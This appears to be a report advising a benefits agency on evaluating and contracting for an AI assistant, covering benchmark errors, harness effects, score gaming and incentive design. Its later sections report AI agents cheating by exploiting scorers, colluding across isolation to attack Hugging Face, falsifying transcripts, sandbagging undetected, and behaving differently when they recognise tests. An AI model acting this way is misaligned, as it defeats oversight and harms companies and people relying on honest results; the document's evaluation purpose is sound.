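That score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy gives the same program 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The agency should ask for the scores of an assistant that always refuses and one that never does, and reject any scoring rule that puts either near the top.

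Individual test items can also be wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Both test capability rather than safety, but they show how much measurement error can remain in widely used benchmarks even after experts have checked them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the older benchmark, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model passes an item if its repair passes hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed every item before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One test, for instance, rejected any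 repair without a function named `get_annotation`, although the instructions never gave that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not request.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 hard items. It amounts to 82 items, about 16% of the full 500. The 362 items outside the hard set did not go through the same audit.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks (27% of the benchmark) as broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 (34%).

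Some of the SWE-bench Pro faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete repairs pass. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks are both broken and passed.

OpenAI has a motive to blame these tests when its own models fail them, but it also reported faults that inflate models' scores. Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

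The agency should therefore have benefits advisers rework a sample of items by hand, including both answers that the benchmark marked right and answers it marked wrong. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong will reveal tests that are too strict but not those that are too lenient.

### Whether scores still separate products

A benchmark cannot help a buyer choose between products that all score close to the maximum. Faulty items can lower the highest achievable score without anyone noticing. If no model could fairly pass the 82 flawed items in SWE-bench Verified, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, leaving little room for improvement. The remaining differences between models might also reflect exposure to the items, since OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could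 reproduce the wording or the official solution of some of them.

Small gaps between scores also arise by chance. Suppose one assistant answers 291 of 300 entitlement questions correctly and another answers 294 of a different 300. Two assistants with the same true success rate of 97.5% would differ by three or more correct answers about half the time. The agency should ask for the uncertainty range for each score, or have both assistants answer the same questions and count those where their results differ.

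The number of models in a comparison also matters. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

An easy benchmark can still be useful as a minimum requirement. If every serious bidder refuses all 100 forgery requests in a test, the results don't help the agency choose among them, but it would want to know if another bidder did not refuse them all.

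### Whether the tested configuration is the deployed one

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and settings a tester uses to run the model. ARC-AGI-3, another capability test, shows how large the harness's effect can be. In it, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two best scores for the same model on the same set of games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses memory features OpenAI designed for its models. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses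 long histories.

The harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Across six reasoning-effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The choice of harness therefore also determined whether scores differed enough to distinguish the settings.

Readers easily lose track of which setup produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the standard harness.

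OpenAI thinks testers should use the settings its customers use. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when engineers kept the model's past reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests all providers in the same way, but now reports both results.

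An agency comparing bids can ask each bidder for one run under common conditions. For the contract itself, it needs a run of the product that claimants will use, with the integrator's instructions, filters and database connection in place. The bare model's score could make that product look safer or less safe than it is. A filter may stop harmful answers that the bare model would give, while the connection to claimants' records creates a risk of leaks that the bare model does not have. In a test for dangerous abilities, a harness that discards the model's plans after every step would make the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

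Developers' own safety figures also need checking. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in 0%. A buyer would want to know whether the 0% figure was also measured without those safeguards, and how many trials it is based on.

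### Testers and annotators in the ARIA pilot

Even in the right configuration, a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how people behave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to include people's behaviour in a pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations submitted seven applications for three harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. In one task, the application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, much as the benefits assistant has to keep claimants' details private.

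NIST ran scripted prompts through the applications, had 51 "red teamers" try to make them break their rules, and had 19 field testers use them for everyday purposes. The testers filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators judged transcripts of the 508 conversations. NIST (2025) turned the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples.

| Task | Scripted prompts: annotators | Red teaming: annotators | Red teaming: testers | Field testing: annotators | Field testing: testers |
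|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV plots | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Each row covers a different application and task, so NIST warns against comparing rows. Field testers reported more risk than annotators did for the television application, and less for the other two. One plausible reason is that viewers know at once when a series has been spoiled for them, but a traveller may not notice that a recommended bus route does not exist. Benefit claimants are more like the traveller, since many will not know that the advice they received was wrong.

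Part of the gap comes from the method, because testers rated things such as completeness and satisfaction, while annotators answered other questions, such as whether the application had broken a rule. In the judgements that NIST labels "non-calibrated", annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of 741 cases. With 19 field testers, the pilot is too small to show which group was right more often, but it shows that the choice of judge can change the result.

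NIST's way of combining the scores is worth copying. It averaged scores across testers and annotators within each kind of testing, and in all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three resulting averages. A good result on scripted prompts therefore could not offset a bad one with real people. The work has continued since the pilot, and NIST lists a planning manual for such evaluations, dated September 2026.

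### Benchmarks beside other methods

Money spent on benchmarks leaves the agency less for other ways of checking a system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares benchmarks with red teaming, AI impact assessments and audits. Red teaming, which NIST's 51 testers carried out, is a deliberate search for failures. An AI impact assessment is a document that sets out a system's purpose, expected benefits and risks. An audit is a periodic examination of a system in use.

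| Method | Usual timing | Period covered | Scope | Shows causal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Before launch | Short | Narrow | No |
| Red teaming | Before launch | Short | Medium | No |
| AI impact assessment | Before development | Medium | Broad | No |
| Audit | After launch | Long | Broad | No |

The last column is the same throughout because none of the methods uses a control group. A benchmark might show that the assistant answers 99% of test questions correctly, and an audit might confirm that it follows its rules in live use. Neither would show whether the assistant helps claimants receive more of the money they are entitled to. To test this, the agency could introduce the assistant in half its offices, chosen at random, and compare payments and appeals with the other half. Ho and colleagues want randomised trials and pilots of this kind to become a normal part of AI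 evaluation. But such a trial takes months, and the integrator may change the model before it ends.

InjecAgent and AgentHarm consist almost entirely of hostile inputs, so Ho and colleagues go too far when they argue that static tests cannot capture such inputs. However, a fixed test does lack an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

Benchmarks also have advantages that the other three methods lack. They are usually cheap. Desai and colleagues ran 56 of them on 53 models, while NIST needed 70 testers and seven annotators for seven applications. But a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Benchmarks are also repeatable, so when the developer replaces the model under the benefits assistant, the evaluator can rerun the same questions the same day and see which answers have changed. And because two integrators can take the same test, the agency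 can compare their bids on something other than the integrators' own descriptions.

Outsiders can also inspect a benchmark, which they cannot do with an expert's general impression. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the items, run the tests and look at the failed repairs. Correcting such faults makes old and new scores incomparable, so the agency should record the benchmark version, the harness and the scoring rule with each score.

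## How scores rise without safety, and how to detect it

A benchmark with correct items and a sensible scoring rule can still mislead a buyer if the developer, a contractor such as the integrator in the benefits case, or the model itself games it. Payments and rankings give companies a motive, but gaming does not require intent. A developer that tests ten versions of a model and publishes the highest score may believe it has simply chosen its best product.

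Different forms of gaming leave different signs, so each needs its own check.

| Who | What happens | Sign it leaves | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests many variants and reports the best score | The chosen variant scores lower when somebody tests it again | A fresh test of that variant alone |
| Developer | Trains on the test items or close copies | Old items go better than new ones of equal difficulty | Fresh equivalent items |
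| Developer | Submits a special configuration | Customers cannot reproduce the score | Version records and a re-run on the product customers get |
| Developer | Redefines a threshold or a failure | The score jumps on the day the definition changes | Scoring old and new results under both definitions |
| Contractor | Keeps hard cases out of the count | The counted cases become fewer and easier | A random sample that the buyer draws from all cases |
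| Contractor | Reclassifies incidents | One category shrinks while a neighbouring one grows | A second person classifies a random sample |
| Model | Exploits the scorer | It passes tasks that nobody can solve honestly | Impossible tasks, and a reading of the full record |
| Model | Behaves differently when it recognises a test | The same requests get different treatment in live use | Identical requests in both settings |

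### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, all equally safe. It tests each one once and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true level plus a random error, so the highest score probably belongs to a variant with a lucky error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average c standard errors above the true level, where c depends only on the number of variants.

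| Variants tested | c | Average overstatement if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

With 27 variants, the published score is about 4 points too high. With five variants, the error is still more than half as large, so a contract that limits the developer to five does not solve the problem.

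Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If their true levels have a standard deviation of t and each test has a standard error of s, the best score is on average about c × √(s² + t²) above the average variant. The genuine share of that lead is t² / (s² + t²). With 27 variants and both s and t at 2 points, the winner appears to lead by about 5.7 points, of which half is real improvement and half is test error.

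The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used random comparisons collected from the site to identify models that providers were testing privately, and found 27 from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Providers did not have to publish the scores of their private variants.

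The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, without telling the site, to measure what a provider could gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlapped. This is correct. The ranges were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. The gap of 17 was therefore ordinary noise, but a provider that can publish only the higher score still benefits from it.

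The size of the effect is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated variants arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the calculation above if the standard error is about 5. Arena's figure is more credible because it reflects the amount of voting data. But with four models inside a 17-point gap, even 11 points could move a model up a few places. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer with models on it.

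Arena also argued that any provider may test as many variants as its systems can handle, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Private testing does help with that, but using the same data to choose the model and to report its score inflates the result.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private variants, for example at three at once. Arena instead planned that, if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the overstatement caused by selection, but they don't remove it if the old votes still count. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of it remains. The benefits agency can avoid this problem by having the evaluator test the integrator's chosen version on new questions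 and using only that result.

### Training on the test

According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and the Llama 2 report identified similar contamination. Gains on public benchmarks therefore reflected a mix of real ability and familiarity with the test items.

A developer can also fit a model to the style of a test without using its exact items. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks. Arena responded that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of gains on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection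 to the size of the claim, but a buyer should still look for a large gain on one test with little gain elsewhere.

An evaluator who compares scores on published and fresh questions has to allow for chance and differences in difficulty. Suppose the benefits assistant gets 97% on 300 published questions and 91% on 300 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap. But the fresh questions may be harder. The evaluator can test this by giving both sets to human advisers who have seen neither. If they do equally well on both, contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

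OpenAI used a form of this check for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. It worried that exposure to old software flaws had affected the model's benchmark results, so it built another version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. Recent material reduces the chance of contamination, but a buyer would have more reason to trust new items written by someone other than the developer.

Answers can also leak during a test if they are online and the model is allowed to search the web. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached answers in an unintended way on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the problems is better than marking the answers wrong, because a model that found a leak may also have been able to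 solve the problem without it.

The evaluator could also plant a few questions whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A product that repeatedly gives those wrong answers has probably had access to the answer key.

### Special configurations and moved thresholds

A developer may report a score from a configuration that customers never receive. Singh and colleagues noted that a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the version available to the public. Reiter (2025) relays a claim by Alejandro Cuadron that OpenAI's o1 model scored much lower on SWE-bench Verified in Cuadron's own run than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls this gaming, but grants that OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified.

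A lower score on an independent run is weak evidence of gaming on its own, because an ordinary change of harness can move a score by tens of points. Whether customers can get the configuration that earned the published score matters more. For every published result, the developer should record the model version, harness, filters, scoring rule and number of attempts. The evaluator should then re-run a random part of the test on the delivered product.

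An integrator can lower its reported failure rate by redefining failure, without changing the product. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong benefit amount in 12 of 600 answers, a failure rate of 2%. The integrator then proposes to count only amounts that are wrong by more than 5%, which excludes seven of the 12 errors. The reported rate falls to 0.8%, although claimants get the same answers as before. There may be good reasons to ignore tiny errors, so the agency need not refuse. But it should score the old and new results under both definitions, to separate the effect of the new definition from any change in the assistant.

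A dated change log lets readers see what a developer has changed in its safety reporting and when. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, has one. According to the log, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, after finding a misconfiguration. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI removed a chart comparing metrics "to reduce confusion". Readers can at least see from the log that the chart existed, but its removal makes the comparison harder to check.

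### Easy cases and renamed incidents

The benefits agency's integrator can lower its error rate by changing which conversations count. Suppose that 0.5% of 900 easy conversations and 10% of 100 hard ones go wrong, for an overall error rate of 1.45%. If the integrator sends 80 of the hard cases to human advisers and leaves them out of the count, the rate falls to about 0.7%, although the assistant is no better at either kind of case.

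Handing over difficult cases may still be good for claimants, since the agency wanted the assistant to do this. It becomes gaming if the integrator presents the lower rate as an improvement in the assistant, or if the claimants then wait weeks for an adviser. To distinguish a real improvement from a change in the mix of cases, the agency can report easy and hard cases separately and recalculate the total with the original mix, which gives 1.45% in both periods. It should also draw its own random sample from all conversations, including those that the assistant handed over or the claimant abandoned. It should do this after the conversations have ended, so that the integrator cannot know during them which ones will count.

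Incident counts depend on how the person recording each incident classifies it. Suppose wrong-advice incidents fall from 60 to 20 in a month, while "general complaints" rise from 100 to 140. The agency picks 50 of the 140 complaints at random and has them read by a reviewer who does not know how the integrator classified them. If 15 concern wrong advice, the 140 probably include about 42 wrong-advice cases. Adding the 20 that the integrator reported gives 62, so there may have been no improvement. With a sample of 50, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80. The reviewer should also sample the previous month's complaints, since some of those may have been misfiled too.

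### Models that exploit the scorer

An AI agent can raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

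METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects the test as well as the model.

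How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the result is for. A buyer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. A regulator checking for dangerous abilities has to be more careful, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating, and some shortcuts take considerable skill. The parties should write down their choice before the test and report the number of cheating runs separately.

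In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

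Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their task in the intended way. They looked for a general way to get past this check and attacked a real company to do so, though METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check. Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

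METR's account of the motive rests on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which are the full records of individual runs. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. The finding about motive is still well supported, because most of the messages in the days before the attack were about ways to deceive the scoring process.

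About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification by the agents. An evaluator who relies on transcripts to detect cheating therefore needs a copy that the agent cannot change. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming within a test to degrading the test itself. They analyse that step only partially, but falsifying transcripts is an example of degrading the test.

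Evaluators can also deliberately include impossible tasks as a check. If a task has no honest solution, any pass means that the model misbehaved or the scorer is faulty. For the benefits assistant, an equivalent task is a question that the rules do not settle, where the only correct response is to say so or hand the case to an adviser. Impossible tasks should run in an isolated environment.

### Behaviour that changes under test

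Volkswagen's emissions software, which the US Environmental Protection Agency learned about in 2015, is the standard precedent for a product that behaves differently under test. Repeating the test would have produced the same good result each time, but measuring emissions during an ordinary drive would not have, because the software had no test to detect.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to adapt to test conditions. An AI developer could do the same with a model, but according to Issues in Science and Technology, a model can also adapt without anyone instructing it to. To do so, it must first recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that models were increasingly able to recognise its test environments as tests,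 which complicated the results.

The study tested a training method meant to reduce covert misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. If o3's rate fell only because the model recognised that it was being tested, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, and behave well in all of them. That is a demanding condition, so the training probably had some real effect, but these figures do not show how much.

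Newer measurements show that leading models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

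These figures depend on the method. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, and questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues reported values up to 0.83, but it used other transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure progress. The test also shows only that a model can recognise an evaluation when asked, not that it considers the possibility unprompted.

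To see whether a model recognises tests unprompted, researchers often read its written reasoning. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. A low rate of such remarks is less informative, because models may recognise a test without writing it down. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as saying that this model improved on this measure but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of the same model. But according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), Apollo thought the tests gave little evidence either way because the model's evaluation awareness was high.

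Developers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal computations. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's unofficial digest of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of test transcripts. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Outsiders can do similar work on open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test and real-use prompts in all six such models it examined. A buyer of a closed product has to rely on the developer for this evidence.

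A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's system card distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. For example, a model might correctly note that a benefits question looks artificial and then answer it as it would answer a real claimant. The system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, OpenAI's monitors did not detect it. Evaluators therefore cannot treat the absence of incriminating reasoning as proof that the model made an honest effort.

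*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested the effect on behaviour directly by giving 35 open-weight models, most of them small, the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real.

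The paper argues that test results overstate how safely models behave in deployment. Its averages fit that argument poorly, because a model that behaved well only under test should have complied more often in a "real situation". Either introduction may simply have made the models more cautious. Still, the wording of a test clearly affects its result. Qwen2-7B complied about 30 percentage points more often when the researchers called the situation hypothetical, while pairs of identical harmless prompts gave almost identical results.

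Nayan and colleagues define the Safety Validity Gap as the absolute difference between a safety measure's values in two matched contexts. A buyer can use the gap without knowing why the behaviour changes, but should record its direction, since a product that is safer in live use than in tests is a much smaller problem. They also found that the ability to detect a test, the change in behaviour and the internal signals were only weakly related across models, so a developer's test-awareness score is a poor substitute for comparing the behaviour.

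### Separating gaming from improvement and chance

A better score may reflect chance rather than a better product, especially if the agency acts only after bad results. Suppose the assistant's true error rate stays at 1% and the agency checks 300 answers each month. It will find three errors in an average month, but about six in the worst month of a year. If it demands a repair after that month, the next count will probably be lower even if the integrator does nothing. The agency can get a fairer baseline by drawing a second random sample of the bad month's answers before the repair.

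The evaluator can find out whether a difference between test and live results comes from the questions or the setting by swapping the questions. It submits some of its own questions to the live service unannounced and includes some anonymised claimant questions in the test. The following invented error rates show how the results would differ under two explanations.

| Explanation | Evaluator's questions, test | Evaluator's questions, live | Claimants' questions, test | Claimants' questions, live |
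|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions differ | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Behaviour changes under test | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The result in the first row may occur because claimants ask harder questions or because the integrator tuned the assistant to the evaluator's questions. New evaluator questions of the same difficulty can distinguish these causes, because the error rate would rise on them only if the assistant had been tuned. The result in the second row would be strong evidence of the Volkswagen pattern if the model, instructions and filters were the same in both settings, so the evaluator should check the version records before accusing anyone.

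Real improvement should also appear in measurements that the company had no reason to target. OpenAI built the authorised-target test mentioned earlier after the Hugging Face incident, and the failure rate on it fell to 0% with GPT-6 Astra. In a separate simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

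The second result makes it more likely that the improvement is real, but suggests that it is smaller than the 0% implies. Because the two tests measured different behaviours, they cannot show how much of the first result comes from fitting the test. OpenAI cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A new test of the same behaviour, written by an outside evaluator after OpenAI had finished training the model, would provide better evidence.

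## Deciding how much payment should depend on the score

Fresh questions and random samples help the benefits agency detect gaming. The agency can also make gaming less attractive by letting less money depend on the score. This helps with honest integrators too, because even they will move staff to work that earns a bonus from work that doesn't.

### When tasks compete for effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so few contracts contain incentive pay. Home renovation contracts, for example, rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and the clause would be easy to write. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such a clause, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers being able to specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder cannot cut corners to finish sooner. A homeowner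 who paid for speed might get careless work. They concede that another reason may be that homeowners often change the design, which makes the deadline meaningless.

In their model, a contractor divides its attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. It will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and divide that work as the buyer asks. Once the measured task earns a bonus, an hour spent on it pays more than an hour on the other task, so the contractor spends all its time on the measured task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus.

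For example, suppose the integrator's team will do ten days of work a month for a fixed fee, and the value to the agency is the number of days spent on eligibility answers multiplied by the number spent on everything else. With an even split, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. Any bonus for eligibility answers leads the team to spend all ten days on them, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. With a larger bonus, the team would work more days, but it would spend them all on eligibility answers, so the value would still be 0.

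Most tasks do not compete this completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a general formula, which without its adjustment for risk is

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × k.

B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. For each unit of effort the contractor adds to the measured task, it drops k units from the unmeasured task. When B₁ = 3 and B₂ = 4, the best bonus depends heavily on k.

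| Unmeasured effort lost per extra unit of measured effort (k) | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (it rises) | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

A negative k means that work on one task makes the other easier. For instance, if the integrator tidies its database of benefit rules, the assistant's answers may become both more accurate and clearer.

The case for flat pay depends on the contractor doing decent work that isn't measured, without a bonus. This is more plausible for a teacher than for a company, which may respond to a fixed fee by cutting costs, as the prison contractor in the first section did. A flat fee therefore needs to be combined with supervision, reputational pressure or the prospect of another contract.

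The best size for a bonus also depends on who owns the asset being used. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant to increase sales bears the loss in its value, but a salaried manager does not. An integrator that owns its software has a similar reason to look after the code. However, it does not bear the losses of claimants who get bad advice, so a large bonus could still put claimants at risk.

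### When the measure rewards the wrong work

A bonus can also waste effort when tasks do not compete. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, judges a performance measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it creates. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a simple version of this analysis that leaves out the cost of risk.

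The contractor chooses two amounts of effort, a = (a₁, a₂), at a cost of ½(a₁² + a₂²). The buyer receives a value of f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ but can measure only g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. It pays a fixed sum plus b for each unit of the measure. The contractor increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so it chooses a = bg. The surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the contractor's cost of effort, is then

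b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²,

where |g|² is g₁² + g₂². This is highest when b = f·g / |g|². The fixed sum only determines how the two sides share the surplus.

Let f = (3, 4), where the first task is eligibility answers and the second is everything else the agency wants. If the agency could pay for value directly, the integrator would choose efforts of 3 and 4, and the surplus would be 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. The surplus is lower when the agency has to pay on an imperfect measure.

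| Measure g | Pay rate b | Efforts | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 (best) | 3 and 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 5 and 0 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | 4 (best) | 4 and 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

When the agency measures only eligibility answers, raising b from 3 to 5 increases the score from 3 to 5 but cuts the surplus by almost half. Raising b to 6 increases the score further but reduces the surplus to zero, so an agency that watched only the score would think each increase in b had worked.

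The broader measure in the last row gives some credit for the second task. It achieves 80% of the possible surplus, compared with 36% for the narrow measure, and it justifies tying payment more strongly to the score. It also induces more total effort, measured as the length of the effort vector, at about 4.5 compared with 3. Total effort is a better comparison than the pay rates of 4 and 3, because pay rates depend on units. If the agency counted every correct answer as two points, the best b would halve and nothing else would change.

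A broader measure can also be worse if the extra part is easy to fake. Suppose the integrator can also spend effort tuning the assistant to the evaluator's phrasing, a third activity that raises the score but has no value to the agency. Then f = (3, 4, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). The best b falls from 3 to 1.5, and the surplus falls from 4.5 to 2.25. If the agency kept b at 3, the surplus would be zero, because the effort spent on tuning would cancel the gain from better answers.

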